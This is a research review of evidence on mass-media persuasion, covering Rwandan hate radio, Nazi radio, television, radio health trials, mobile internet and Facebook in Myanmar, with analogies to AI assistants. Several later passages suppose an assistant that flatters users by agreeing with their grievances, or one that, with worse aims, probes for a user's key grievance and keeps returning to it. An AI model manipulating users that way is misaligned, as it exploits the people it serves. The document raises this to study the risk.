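Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that signal coverage is a poor guide to who listened. Danning worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, a US free-speech organisation, and the question has implications for censorship, but the argument is still worth considering. Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on listening. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe people taking portable radios to the fields, the market and the bar, and Rwandans without a set went to a neighbour's house. Many Rwandan fields are on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

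Danning also points out that 34 per cent of Rwandan households owned a radio in 1991, while only about 20 per cent of the population lived within RTLM's predicted coverage. This gap is weak evidence, because people could have bought their radios to listen to Radio Rwanda.

If people in villages without a signal heard RTLM elsewhere, the comparison would mostly understate the station's effect, because villages with and without a signal would differ less in listening than in coverage. A false effect could arise only if the errors in measuring listening were related to violence in some other way. Danning suggests that the shape of the land may have affected both predicted reception and where families built their houses.

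Danning's second test was whether knowing a village's reception helps to predict how many people took part. Danning fitted the model to three quarters of the villages, used it to predict prosecutions in the rest, and repeated this many times with different divisions. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 per cent without. Danning takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the measure of reception. But only 104 of the 1,065 villages had coverage over half their area, and a typical difference in coverage changed prosecutions by about 12 per cent. An effect of that size could be real and still barely improve predictions when so much else varies between villages. Danning accepts that RTLM probably had some effect.

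In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, the political scientist Scott Straus disputes the popular belief that RTLM was the main cause of the violence. The genocide took place across the country, but RTLM probably did not reach all of it. Most of the killing happened in April and early May, but the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. In 2002, Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. When asked whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 per cent of those who answered said it had not, and none named it as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person.

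The argument from timing has some gaps. Straus had transcripts of only 34 broadcasts, four of which definitely came from the weeks when most of the killing took place, so the absence of extreme messages in them shows little. He also compared the dates when violence began with several guesses about RTLM's range, and found no good match. One of the guesses assumed that high ground had poor reception, but the mountainous north-west, where violence started early, had its own transmitter. Yanagizawa-Drott lists that transmitter at 1,000 watts, ten times the power of the one in Kigali, while a technician who testified at the international tribunal for Rwanda said it was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, Yanagizawa-Drott's map is wrong for much of the country.

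The interviews are more persuasive. Perpetrators had some reason to blame a radio station for what they did, but most did not. Still, a man could truthfully say that a militia leader recruited him, without knowing that the leader had acted because of RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of spillovers would include RTLM's effect on that man, but Straus's survey would miss it. Straus himself concludes that radio spurred on some hardliners, helped leaders to coordinate and showed people who held power. A later version of the article, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), still describes the effects as "marginal and conditional".

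An estimate of 10 per cent is compatible with that description. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a short comment on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, observes that measuring the effect of radio coverage cannot disprove Straus's main claim that the messages mattered only because violence was already under way. The same broadcasts might have done very little in a country at peace.

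In Straus's survey, younger perpetrators were more likely to say that radio had incited them, a hint that inexperience may have made listeners easier to incite. But young men were also prominent in the groups that led the killing, and Straus could not tell whether radio had radicalised its listeners or attracted people who were already extreme.

### German radio before and after Hitler took control

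One group controlled RTLM in Rwanda throughout, but control of German radio passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis within a few years, while the transmitters and most of the audience stayed the same. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used this change to find out how much radio's effect depended on its message.

German radio began in 1923 and was deliberately unpolitical for most of its first years. In 1929 the democratic government began broadcasting political news that favoured its own side, and it gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the radio. He had never been allowed to speak on air before, and he did so 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March.

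Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception, so Adena and colleagues also relied on distance from transmitters, which mostly stood near big cities. This is a weaker method, because city and country people differ in many ways that affect voting. The researchers therefore controlled for population, distance to the nearest city, occupations, religion and earlier election results, and looked at how votes changed as transmitters were added. They also checked whether the signal appeared to influence elections held before radio became political, when it should have had no effect. Ten of these 120 checks were significant at the 10 per cent level, compared with the twelve or so expected by chance.

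In the election of September 1930, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where radio was available. The researchers estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote instead of 18.2 per cent. By the election of March 1933, the Nazis had controlled radio for five weeks, which was enough to undo the effect of nearly four years of broadcasts favouring their opponents. They now gained more where people could listen, and the researchers estimate that without radio they would have won 41.0 per cent instead of 43.9 per cent.

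The reversal is stronger evidence than either election alone, because if districts with radio were simply less inclined to vote for the Nazis, they should have remained so in 1933. The pattern also held when the researchers used the signal strength from any single year between 1928 and 1933, so it did not depend on where new transmitters went up. However, besides taking over the radio in early 1933, the Nazis arrested Communist leaders, suspended civil liberties and attacked opponents' meetings, and some of this may have had more effect in places with good reception. The extra Nazi votes in 1933 may also be due as much to the end of anti-Nazi broadcasts as to the start of Nazi ones.

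Assuming four voters listened to each subscribed set, the persuasion rate of German political radio fell from 36.8 per cent in 1930 to 9.8 per cent in 1933. But the two campaigns differed. In 1930 listeners were asked not to vote for extremists, which they could do by staying at home, whereas in 1933 they were asked to vote for one particular party. The 1933 campaign was also shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, many of whom had no radio. The fall in the rate is therefore not evidence that listeners became harder to persuade as they got used to political radio.

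In another check, which bears more directly on inexperience, the researchers separated the signal a district already had at the previous election from the signal it had gained since. Both slowed the growth of the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933, although one of the four estimates was not statistically significant. Places where radio was well established therefore moved in the same direction as places where it was newer. This gives no reason to think that the established audience was immune, but it is not a proper comparison of experienced listeners with newcomers. A stronger signal may just have given existing listeners better reception, people in newly covered districts had read newspapers and been to rallies, and political radio was new to everyone in 1930.

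The most relevant lesson for AI assistants may be how quickly radio's influence changed direction. Listeners had already bought sets and formed the habit of listening, mostly for music, sport and entertainment, so the Nazis had an audience as soon as they took over radio. A company or government that took over a popular assistant would also gain its existing users. Tests of how the assistant affects newcomers under its present owner would then be little help in predicting its effects under the next one.

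### When listeners already disagree

The effect of Nazi radio also depended on what its listeners already thought. Adena and colleagues measured hostility to Jews in German cities in the later 1930s by counting antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and Jews deported before deportation became systematic in 1942. Many of the early deportations followed denunciations by neighbours. On average, cities with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger had 22 per cent more letters and 21 per cent more deportations.

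The average effect combined opposite reactions in cities with and without a long history of antisemitism. To identify cities with that history, the researchers went back to the Black Death, when mobs in many German towns attacked Jews, whom they blamed for the plague. Among cities that had a Jewish community at the time, those where such attacks took place responded to Nazi radio much more strongly than the average city. In those without attacks, a stronger radio signal was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. The propaganda seems to have backfired there, perhaps because people who heard claims they knew to be false came to distrust the regime.

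Violence in the fourteenth century is a very indirect measure of attitudes in the 1930s, and the two groups of cities may have differed in other ways. The researchers also found no significant effect of radio on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, possibly because party officials organised most of them. But Nazi radio had a larger effect on letters and deportations where more people had voted for the extreme right in 1924, which also suggests that sympathetic listeners responded more.

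This supports Mercier's view that propaganda works mainly on people who already lean towards it. It also makes any added vulnerability from inexperience harder to measure. Suppose an assistant recommends a vaccine to villagers who are new to the internet and to city dwellers who are not. If the villagers already trust the clinic and the city dwellers have heard rumours about side effects, the villagers will probably respond more, even if inexperience has no effect. A fair comparison would also have to match the two groups on their earlier views on vaccines.

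Prior attitudes may have played a part in Rwanda too, where ethnic violence went back decades and a civil war was under way. Yanagizawa-Drott could not measure attitudes village by village, but he found that RTLM had less effect on individual violence where Tutsis made up a larger share of the population. Potential attackers may have thought attacking was more dangerous there, so this result could reflect fear as much as opinion.

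### Television in rural India and Fiji

Radio propaganda was meant to persuade. Television dramas can also change what viewers think and do, even if their makers only want to entertain. This is influence more than persuasion, but it is relevant to people who have seen little of the world that television depicts.

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) studied the arrival of cable television in rural India. It used a survey of about 2,700 households in 180 villages, repeated each year from 2001 to 2003, and compared changes in villages that got cable in those years with changes in the others. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children, possibly because popular cable dramas showed city women with more education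 and freedom than most viewers had.

Only 21 villages got cable during the survey, so the results depend heavily on what else happened in those few places. Cable operators also chose which villages to serve and may have preferred those that were already changing, though Jensen and Oster argue that differences in earlier trends do not explain their results. Most of the evidence is answers given to an interviewer, and a woman who has watched city dramas may have learned which answers sound modern without changing her mind. The survey also included only households with someone aged 50 or over.

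Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results. But when they combined the survey questions in a way they considered better grounded in theory, the effect on attitudes to violence shrank and the effect on women's autonomy weakened. They also found errors in how the original study measured school enrolment, and doubted whether the sample was large enough.

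The most interesting result of the cable study is that it found no effect on uneducated women. If people with the least knowledge of the wider world were the easiest to influence, these women should have changed the most. In Rwanda, radio had more effect where people had less schooling. The two results are hard to compare, because responding to a drama about city life is very different from answering a call to violence, and the cable study covered so few villages that it could have missed a real effect on uneducated women. These women may also have watched less, or had less power to act on what they saw. But the contrast is a good reason not to treat a lack of schooling as a general sign that someone will be easy to persuade.

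Neither cable study directly measured inexperience with media. Many Indian villages could already receive the state broadcaster, Doordarshan, so cable often added channels for people who were used to television. Researchers could have learned more about the role of inexperience by comparing cable's effect in villages where most people had watched Doordarshan for years with its effect in villages where few had.

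Fiji comes closer to a first encounter. Television reached the province of Nadroga in 1995. For *Eating Behaviours and Attitudes Following Prolonged Exposure to Television among Ethnic Fijian Adolescent Girls* (2002), Becker and colleagues surveyed 63 schoolgirls within weeks of television's arrival and another 65 three years later. The share whose answers to a questionnaire suggested disordered eating rose from 13 to 29 per cent. No girls in 1995 said they made themselves vomit to control their weight, but 11 per cent did in 1998. In interviews, some girls said they wanted to lose weight to look like characters on television, although their culture had traditionally admired a robust figure.

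The main result, however, is a rise from 8 girls to 19. With samples this small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The study also had no comparison group in a part of Fiji without television, so it cannot separate the effect of television from the effects of anything else that changed between 1995 and 1998, such as schooling, tourism or contact with relatives abroad. The two surveys covered different girls, and those in the second may have been more willing to talk about dieting.

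Girls who grow up with television also see thin actresses, and many of them diet. Becker and colleagues did not compare the Fijian girls with any such group, so even if television caused the whole increase, their study cannot show that the Fijian girls were vulnerable because they had never seen television before. They are still often cited as an example of this.

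## Randomised trials of radio broadcasts

When a lottery decides which places hear a broadcast, researchers do not have to rely on hills blocking the signal to get a comparison group. The places that hear the broadcast should on average resemble those that do not, even in ways nobody has measured. Researchers can also choose what the comparison group hears, which lets them separate the effect of a message from the effect of listening to the radio.

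Randomisation also has drawbacks. Nobody could ethically randomise exposure to a station like RTLM, so the trials test programmes meant to do good. There are also few stations to randomise, which can easily produce unequal groups. *Effect of a mass radio campaign on family behaviours and child survival* (Sarrassat, Meda and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a child-health campaign in Burkina Faso. A lottery assigned seven areas to receive the campaign and another seven to go without it. In the two years before it began, about 112 of every 1,000 children in the campaign areas died between the ages of one month and five years, against 83 in the other areas. The researchers adjusted for this gap, but it made their results harder to interpret.

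Researchers can instead randomise small groups of people and play recordings to them. The participants then reliably hear the programme, but in a setting the researchers have arranged.

### A reconciliation drama in Rwanda

Ten years after the genocide, the organisation LaBenevolencija launched a radio soap opera in Rwanda called *Musekeweya* (New Dawn). In it, two communities fight after a land shortage, and a young couple, one from each side, start a movement for peace. The communities stand for Hutus and Tutsis, whom the writers could not name because of censorship. Characters also teach psychological lessons, such as that mass violence builds up in small steps and that people can recover from trauma.

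In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the drama New Dawn on 480 adults in 12 communities. Eight were ordinary rural communities, two consisted of genocide survivors and two of Twa, a small minority. Paluck paired similar communities, then randomly assigned one of each pair to New Dawn and the other to a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, Rwandan research assistants played each group four 20-minute episodes on a portable stereo over drinks. Paluck asked the health groups not to listen to New Dawn at home and promised them recordings of it afterwards. If some listened anyway, the trial would understate the drama's effect.

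At the end of the year, interviewers read out statements, and participants showed how much they agreed by pointing to one of four circles of increasing size. New Dawn's listeners were no more likely than the health groups to believe its lessons that violence builds up gradually and that bystanders share responsibility for it, and they were slightly less likely to believe its lesson that people recover from trauma.

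New Dawn did change listeners' view of social norms, meaning shared ideas of how people behave and ought to behave. After a year of the programme, someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group had about a 40 per cent chance. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences.

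The questionnaire separates norms from beliefs less clearly than the theory does. Paluck counted "It is naive to trust" as a statement about norms, but participants could easily have taken it as asking for their own opinion. There was also only one question for each idea. It may be safer to say that the drama's explicit lessons failed, while its characters' example changed what listeners thought was proper.

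Behaviour changed too. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of recordings to share, and discreetly took notes on the discussion. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing everything to a local official, and the others agreed. Paluck counted one dissenting opinion across the six health groups and seven across the six New Dawn groups. The result rests on only 12 conversations, but the participants thought the research was over, so they were probably not just repeating what they expected an interviewer to want.

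Paluck suggests that participants kept their beliefs because they had so much experience of the subject. The drama taught that mass violence does not come suddenly, but one person who had lived through it recalled that it "fell upon us like a sudden rain". This fits Sperber and colleagues' argument that people check what they hear against what they already know.

Most participants were also used to radio, so the trial tested a new message on an experienced audience. In *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution*, a companion paper that adds two prisons to the 12 communities, Paluck and Green report that 93 per cent of men and 81 per cent of women already listened regularly.

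People who listen together also learn how their neighbours react. If the group cheers for the young couple, each listener can see that others approve of them. Paluck could not separate this effect from that of the drama, because every group listened together. An assistant that gives the same message to a woman alone on her phone would not show her how her neighbours react. It could tell her what they think, truthfully or not, but she would have to ask them to check.

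### A talk show in eastern Congo

Paluck's next trial, *Is it better not to talk?* (2010), tested whether discussion would help a drama reduce conflict. For a year, radio stations in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo broadcast a soap opera about relations between groups. In a randomly chosen half of the broadcast regions, they added a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss these issues, consider tolerant opinions and see things from other groups' point of view.

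People in the talk-show regions did discuss more, but they were also less tolerant than people who had heard only the soap opera, thought more about their grievances and were less likely to help community members they disliked. Blattman wrote in a blog post on early results that helping was measured by donations of food aid, and that the talk show also had some positive effect on democratic attitudes. Every region heard the soap opera, so the trial measured only the effect of adding the talk show. The two programmes together could still have left people more tolerant than no programme at all.

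People may have talked mostly with others who shared their grievances. In the Rwanda paper, Paluck had noted earlier research in which discussion exaggerated a group's existing attitudes. Blattman wonders whether a different host or different topics would have changed the result, and a trial of one talk show cannot rule that out.

An AI assistant also prompts discussion, and the Congo result is a good reason not to assume that discussion makes a well-meant message more effective. An assistant that mostly agrees with a user's complaints about the next village could deepen the grievance, much as like-minded neighbours would.

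The analogy is poor in other respects. The Congolese listeners talked mainly to one another, and the host could not respond to what they said at home. An assistant receives every reply, so it can correct a rumour or raise the other side's point of view. People may also find it easier to concede a point in private, when nobody from their own group is listening. But an assistant with worse aims could use the same advantages, for example by finding out which grievance matters most to a user and returning to it.

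### Radios for women who had none

*Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) comes closest of these trials to randomising first exposure. The researchers ran two lotteries in rural Burkina Faso, in communities with almost no television, newspapers or social media. In the first, they chose eight of 16 community radio stations to broadcast a family-planning campaign for two and a half years. In the second, they chose about half of the households that had no radio, in areas with and without the campaign, and offered the women in them a solar-powered radio.

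The campaign came from Development Media International (DMI), a non-profit that employs Murray, though she did not handle the data. It consisted of ten short spots a day and three hour-long phone-in programmes a week. The other eight stations kept their usual mix of news, music, debates and call-in shows.

About a year and a half after the women received their radios, the researchers asked who was using modern contraception. The figures below cover women whose households had no radio at the start. They are approximate because they are calculated from the reported effects and percentage changes.

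| | Ordinary programmes | Ordinary programmes plus campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Not offered a radio | 33% | 33% |
| Offered a radio | 28% | 38% |

Being offered a radio lowered contraceptive use by 4.6 percentage points in areas without the campaign and raised it by 5.3 points in areas with it. The campaign therefore made a difference of about 10 points among women offered a radio. Among all women surveyed, including those who already owned a radio, it raised use by 5.1 points, from 29.5 per cent. Clinics in the campaign areas also gave out more contraceptives, so the increase was not only in what women told interviewers.

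The fall in use without the campaign is surprising because previous studies, such as the one of cable television in India, had found that new media led to smaller families. Women offered a radio also heard more about family planning than women who were not, and they did not come to want more children or believe more myths about contraception. Glennerster and colleagues conjecture that radio made the women more aware of what their own community thought. Men presented most programmes. Debates and call-in shows filled 17 per cent of peak listening time, and callers often condemned family planning while hosts felt unprepared to contradict them.

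Consistent with this, the fall was largest, at 8.7 points, among women who had not wanted another pregnancy but were not using contraception when the trial began. Social pressure may have kept them from acting on their wishes. This explanation also fits the findings from Rwanda, where radio changed ideas about proper behaviour more than private beliefs. But the overall fall is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), so it would be worth repeating the trial before relying on the result.

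### Were the new radio owners easier to persuade?

The Burkina Faso trial also provides a rough estimate of newcomers' added vulnerability, although the researchers did not set out to measure it. The campaign raised contraceptive use by 9.9 points among women offered a radio (5.3 plus 4.6) and by 7.0 points among women who already had one at home. The 2.9-point difference is consistent with newcomers being more vulnerable, but it could easily be due to chance. Judging from the reported p-values, the true difference could be between about −4 and +10 points.

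The comparison has other weaknesses, which would make new owners look less responsive than they were. Women without a radio had slightly less schooling and were slightly less likely to use contraception at the start. More than a quarter of the women chosen to receive a radio never got one, often because they were away working in distant fields, and over a third of the radios had stopped working by the end.

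The women given radios were not entirely new to broadcasts either. The gift only roughly doubled their listening, by a little over an hour a week, so they must already have been hearing about an hour a week elsewhere. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes them as women without previous access to mass media. By the end of the trial, a third of the households not offered a radio also had one.

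The campaign had the most effect on women who were already using contraception at the start, many of whom would otherwise have stopped. At the end, 59 per cent of this group were using it, compared with 48 per cent without the campaign. The campaign also had more effect on women who knew more about contraception, and no detectable effect on those who had no unmet need for it at the start. These comparisons are exploratory, and knowledge of contraception differs from knowledge of media, but the results do not support the idea that the least informed people are the easiest to persuade.

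Unlike New Dawn, the campaign changed factual beliefs. The share of women who thought contraception causes sterility fell from 26 to 17 per cent. One possible reason is that Rwandans had lived through the violence that the drama tried to explain, whereas few women could check a claim about sterility from their own experience.

### Size, duration and direction

Glennerster and colleagues estimated the campaign's persuasion rate at 8.1 per cent, close to the 9.8 per cent that Adena and colleagues estimated for Nazi radio in 1933. Such comparisons are unreliable because the rate depends on whom researchers count as reached. The 8.1 per cent figure counts every woman in the campaign areas who often listened to the radio as reached, and no women elsewhere. The share of women who had heard about family planning in the past month rose from 63 to 80 per cent. If researchers counted those women as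 reached instead, the formula given earlier would yield about 34 per cent. That is probably too high, because the campaign also gave better information to women who would have heard something anyway.

Effects also depend on the behaviour a broadcast promotes. In the child-health trial, clinic visits by children under five rose by 35 per cent more than they would have without the campaign, but Sarrassat and colleagues detected no effect on child deaths. Deaths were falling quickly everywhere, which made an effect hard to detect. An earlier report on the same trial, *Behavior Change After 20 Months of a Radio Campaign* (2015), found that mothers became more likely to seek treatment for some illnesses but barely changed daily habits such as washing hands with soap. An assistant may likewise be better at getting someone to visit a clinic once than at changing what the family does every day.

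The trials provide little evidence about how long effects last after a broadcast ends. In Burkina Faso, clinics gave out more contraceptives within a few months of the campaign's start and continued to do so throughout its two and a half years, but the final survey took place as the broadcasts were ending. Green and co-authors (2021) invited people to hear a radio drama about HIV and interviewed them again two weeks later. Support had risen for disclosing one's HIV status and for political candidates who promised better treatment, but two weeks is too short to tell whether such changes would last until an election.

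The direction of an effect can be hard to predict even when everyone involved means well. In Mali, Jaimie Bleck and Kristin Michelitch gave solar radios to women and low-status men in five villages and flashlights to the same groups in five others. According to preliminary results in Notre Dame's *Giving Voice to the Voiceless in Rural Mali* (2013), radio made women less likely to automatically adopt the opinions of chiefs and imams. In Burkina Faso, radio seems to have increased the pressure to conform. Differences in what the stations broadcast may explain this, but ten villages are too few to be sure that the Malian result is real.

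### Consent to a good cause

Paluck asked every participant in Rwanda for consent, though she described the purpose broadly, as learning what Rwandans thought of radio programmes. Researchers who randomise whole stations cannot ask every listener for consent. The family-planning trial covered areas with about 5 million people. Ethics committees approved it and the stations agreed to take part, but most listeners had no say. In the child-health trial, the researchers told women that the survey was about their children's health and did not mention the radio campaign, presumably to avoid influencing their answers.

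A station's agreement is also a poor substitute for its listeners' agreement. Murray, Remes and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Saturation+ Approach to Behavior Change* that stations gave the child-health campaign free airtime in return for training, equipment and investment in solar power. A station with unreliable electricity has a strong reason to accept such an offer, whatever its listeners would think of the messages.

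Consent matters even when a broadcast is beneficial. The family-planning campaign corrected false beliefs and helped women to act on wishes they already had, and women in the campaign areas reported better health and well-being, whereas RTLM helped to get people killed. This difference matters a great deal for whether a broadcast should go ahead, but it does not determine who may decide to influence a community without asking it. Some callers in Burkina Faso thought that a wife needed her husband's permission to use contraception, and they would probably have rejected the campaign, while women who wanted to avoid pregnancy might have rejected the call-in shows.

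Good intentions also do not replace consent when nobody knows what effect a programme will have. The Congolese talk show was meant to increase tolerance but reduced it. Even an accurate campaign may use methods that listeners would want to know about. DMI had an actor phone in regularly as "Commandant Zabra" to repeat common myths about contraception so that the presenters could refute them. Any listeners who thought he was a real caller were misled about who was speaking, though not about contraception.

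Radio campaigns are public, so a husband, an imam or a rival station can hear what DMI broadcasts and argue with it. If an assistant pursued the same health goal in thousands of private conversations, people outside those conversations might not know there was anything to object to.

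## Mobile internet and Facebook: coverage studies and the Myanmar investigations

A radio trial tests one programme at a time, whereas mobile internet brings people news, gossip, advertising and propaganda all at once. Researchers can measure how opinions change when it arrives, but they can rarely tell which messages changed them. The best evidence comes from maps of network coverage, which economists have used much as they have used maps of radio reception. A much better-known but less controlled case is Myanmar, where millions of people came online through Facebook shortly before the army's attacks on the Rohingya.

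### Mobile coverage and trust in government

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. 3G was the first kind of mobile network that let people browse freely and watch videos on their phones. In simplified form, the equation was

approval = γc + region effect + year effect + controls + error

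where

- approval is 1 if a person has confidence in the national government and 0 if not;
- c is the share of the region's population living within 3G coverage that year;
- γ is the effect of going from no coverage to full coverage;
- the region effect allows for lasting differences between regions, and the year effect for changes that happen everywhere at once;
- the controls include the person's age, schooling and job, and the region's income.

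The equation therefore compares changes in opinion between regions that gained coverage quickly and regions that gained it slowly. The estimate of γ was −0.063. Coverage in the average region rose by 39 percentage points over the decade, which implies that confidence in the government fell by about 2.5 points, from an average of 51 per cent. Among rural people it fell by 3.5 points. The share of people who thought corruption was widespread in their government rose by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent.

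The data give little sign that operators expanded first in places where trust was already falling. In 452 regions, coverage jumped by more than 50 points within a year, and approval fell just after the jump, not before it. Older 2G networks, which carry calls and texts but very little internet, did not reduce approval. 3G also did not change people's confidence in their local police, whom they can judge without going online.

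Guriev and colleagues also used lightning to estimate the effect, because it damages equipment and so slows the spread of networks, especially in poorer countries. This method gave an effect about 2.5 times as large in the poorer half of countries. It relies on the assumption that, after controls, lightning has no other connection with trends in trust.

### Credulous or better informed?

People who lose trust in their government after coming online may have believed false rumours, or they may have learned what their government was doing. Several results favour the second explanation. 3G had no effect on approval where governments censored the internet, although it brought people online there too, so what people saw online seems to have mattered more than having the phone. Approval fell most where governments controlled newspapers and television but did not censor the internet. In the eight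 least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, approval rose with 3G coverage.

Opinions also followed real events more closely where people had 3G. The researchers used an index of corruption incidents based on analysts' reports for investors. When the index rose by one standard deviation, the share of people who considered their government clean fell by 2.9 percentage points in regions with full coverage and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points in regions with none.

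However, Guriev and colleagues had no data on how much false news people saw, so they could not rule out that it also reduced trust. Their results for European elections suggest that 3G did more than inform voters. A decade of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by about 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, but the rest of the opposition did not gain. If voters had only learned about the government's failings, other opposition parties should have benefited too. Simple, angry messages may just spread better on social media.

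Opinions changed most among the people one might expect to have the least experience. The effect was twice as large among people without internet at home as among those with it. It was also larger among people who were rural, poorer or less schooled, and absent among people with a university education. This pattern suggests added vulnerability, but it could arise even if everyone reasoned in the same way.

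Suppose a woman who is new to the internet thinks her government is equally likely to be honest or corrupt, and that reports of scandals are twice as likely to appear if it is corrupt. The first report she hears lowers her confidence that it is honest from 50 to 33 per cent, a change of 17 points. A second, independent report would lower it to 20 per cent, and a third to 11. If a neighbour began with the same view but has already heard two reports, a third lowers his confidence by only 9 points. By this measure she is 8 points more vulnerable than he is, though no more gullible. If all the reports are false, he ends up further from the truth than she does.

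The survey results could reflect this kind of catching up, greater credulity, or both. People under 25 responded less than older people, even though the young generally have less experience of politics and persuasion, but they may already have been using the internet. The study also measures coverage rather than use, so a group could show a larger response just because more of its members began spending time online.

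Messages may spread well beyond the person holding the phone. If only phone owners saw messages critical of the government, the main estimates imply a persuasion rate of at most 17.6 per cent, but the lightning estimates for poorer countries imply an impossible 115 per cent. Guriev and colleagues think each connected phone probably reached several people, though those estimates may instead be too high. An assistant's advice could also spread this way, and people who hear it second-hand may not know that it came from a machine.

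### Phones and protest in Africa

Mobile phones can also change what people do by letting them talk to one another. In *Liberation Technology*, published by Microeconomic Insights, the economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei summarize their research on how 2G coverage affected protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012. They compared small areas within the same country and, like Guriev and colleagues after them, used lightning to predict where networks would spread slowly.

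Coverage increased protests only during economic downturns. When a country's growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The effect was larger in undemocratic countries, in places with a history of conflict, and where the government controlled the traditional media.

Most of the protest data came from news reports, and reporters may hear about protests more easily in places with phones. But this bias should also have produced an effect in good years, and the researchers found none. Surveys that asked people whether they had protested gave similar results. Manacorda and Tesei attribute about half of the effect to better information and half to coordination, since people are more willing to protest if they know others are going.

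The phones apparently helped people act on grievances they already had, much as Straus thought radio did in Rwanda. Guriev and colleagues found no fall in government approval from 2G, and suggest that the protesters were a politically active minority, while the majority's opinions changed only with 3G. Newcomers need not be credulous to produce either result. A change in what people do is therefore poor evidence of a change in what they believe, which matters when a group of new users suddenly starts acting on an assistant's advice.

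### How Facebook became Myanmar's internet

Myanmar came online unusually fast. Under military rule, a SIM card could cost $1,000 or more. After the government opened the telecoms market, the price fell to as little as $3, according to Media Matters, a US campaign group. About half the population had access to a mobile phone by 2016, according to K4DM's *Deadly Posts* (2025), and some 20 million people were using Facebook by mid-2018.

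Many people newly online in Myanmar reached the rest of the internet through Facebook. A state newspaper remarked that a person without a Facebook identity was like a person without a home address. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Facebook came preinstalled on phones and was often people's first view of the web. Facebook also had an advantage because Google and other large platforms could not yet display Burmese script properly.

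The persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Rakhine State, began long before mobile internet spread in Myanmar. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes decades of laws and policies that left most Rohingya without citizenship and restricted where they could travel, whom they could marry and how many children they could have. In 2012 political parties, monks and officials ran a campaign of hatred against them through publications, speeches, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. Two waves of violence that year killed at least 192 people and displaced more than 140,000.

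On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts, killing 12 people. The army responded within hours by attacking hundreds of villages. Soldiers shot people as they fled, burned others in their homes and committed mass rape. The mission considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. Nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018. The mission concluded that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior generals for genocide.

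Meanwhile, the army was also campaigning on Facebook, sometimes openly. In September 2017 its commander-in-chief posted that the "Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job". Other messages came from accounts that hid their connection with the army. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 and found that they formed one network with clear ties to the military. The pages shared administrators and internet addresses, and sometimes posted the same material within minutes of each other.

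According to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024), investigators found 10,485 items of hate speech on these 43 pages, including pages that claimed to be about celebrities and popular culture. Facebook removed all 43 in August 2018, a year after the attacks began.

### Four possible causes

Accounts of Myanmar tend to blame some mixture of inexperienced users, Facebook's ranking algorithms, weak moderation and the army's campaign. All four were present together, so the case cannot show how much each contributed. It can still establish that some of them existed and offer a few clues about their importance.

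The evidence is strongest for the army's campaign, because investigators could trace who ran the pages. Dawn reports that the military itself used some of the addresses. It is still unknown how many readers changed their minds, and whether that affected the violence. Soldiers did most of the killing, after commanders had flown in two divisions and armed local men. The soldiers may have needed little persuasion from Facebook. But public hatred could have made it easier to recruit helpers and harder for anyone to object, and the mission found that the army had become more popular with the Buddhist majority.

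Facebook's weak moderation in Myanmar is also well established. In early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Organisations in Myanmar had repeatedly warned Facebook about posts that were fuelling attacks on minorities, but it was slow to respond. Hateful posts were also harder for software to find because most people in the country typed with Zawgyi, a way of encoding Burmese letters that differs from the international standard.

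Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy BSR. In its response, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), the company accepted that before 2018 it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. By November 2018 it had hired 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers, roughly one for every 200,000 users. Of the hate speech it acted on, it had found 63 per cent before any user complained, up from 13 per cent in late 2017. These percentages don't show what share of all hate speech it caught.

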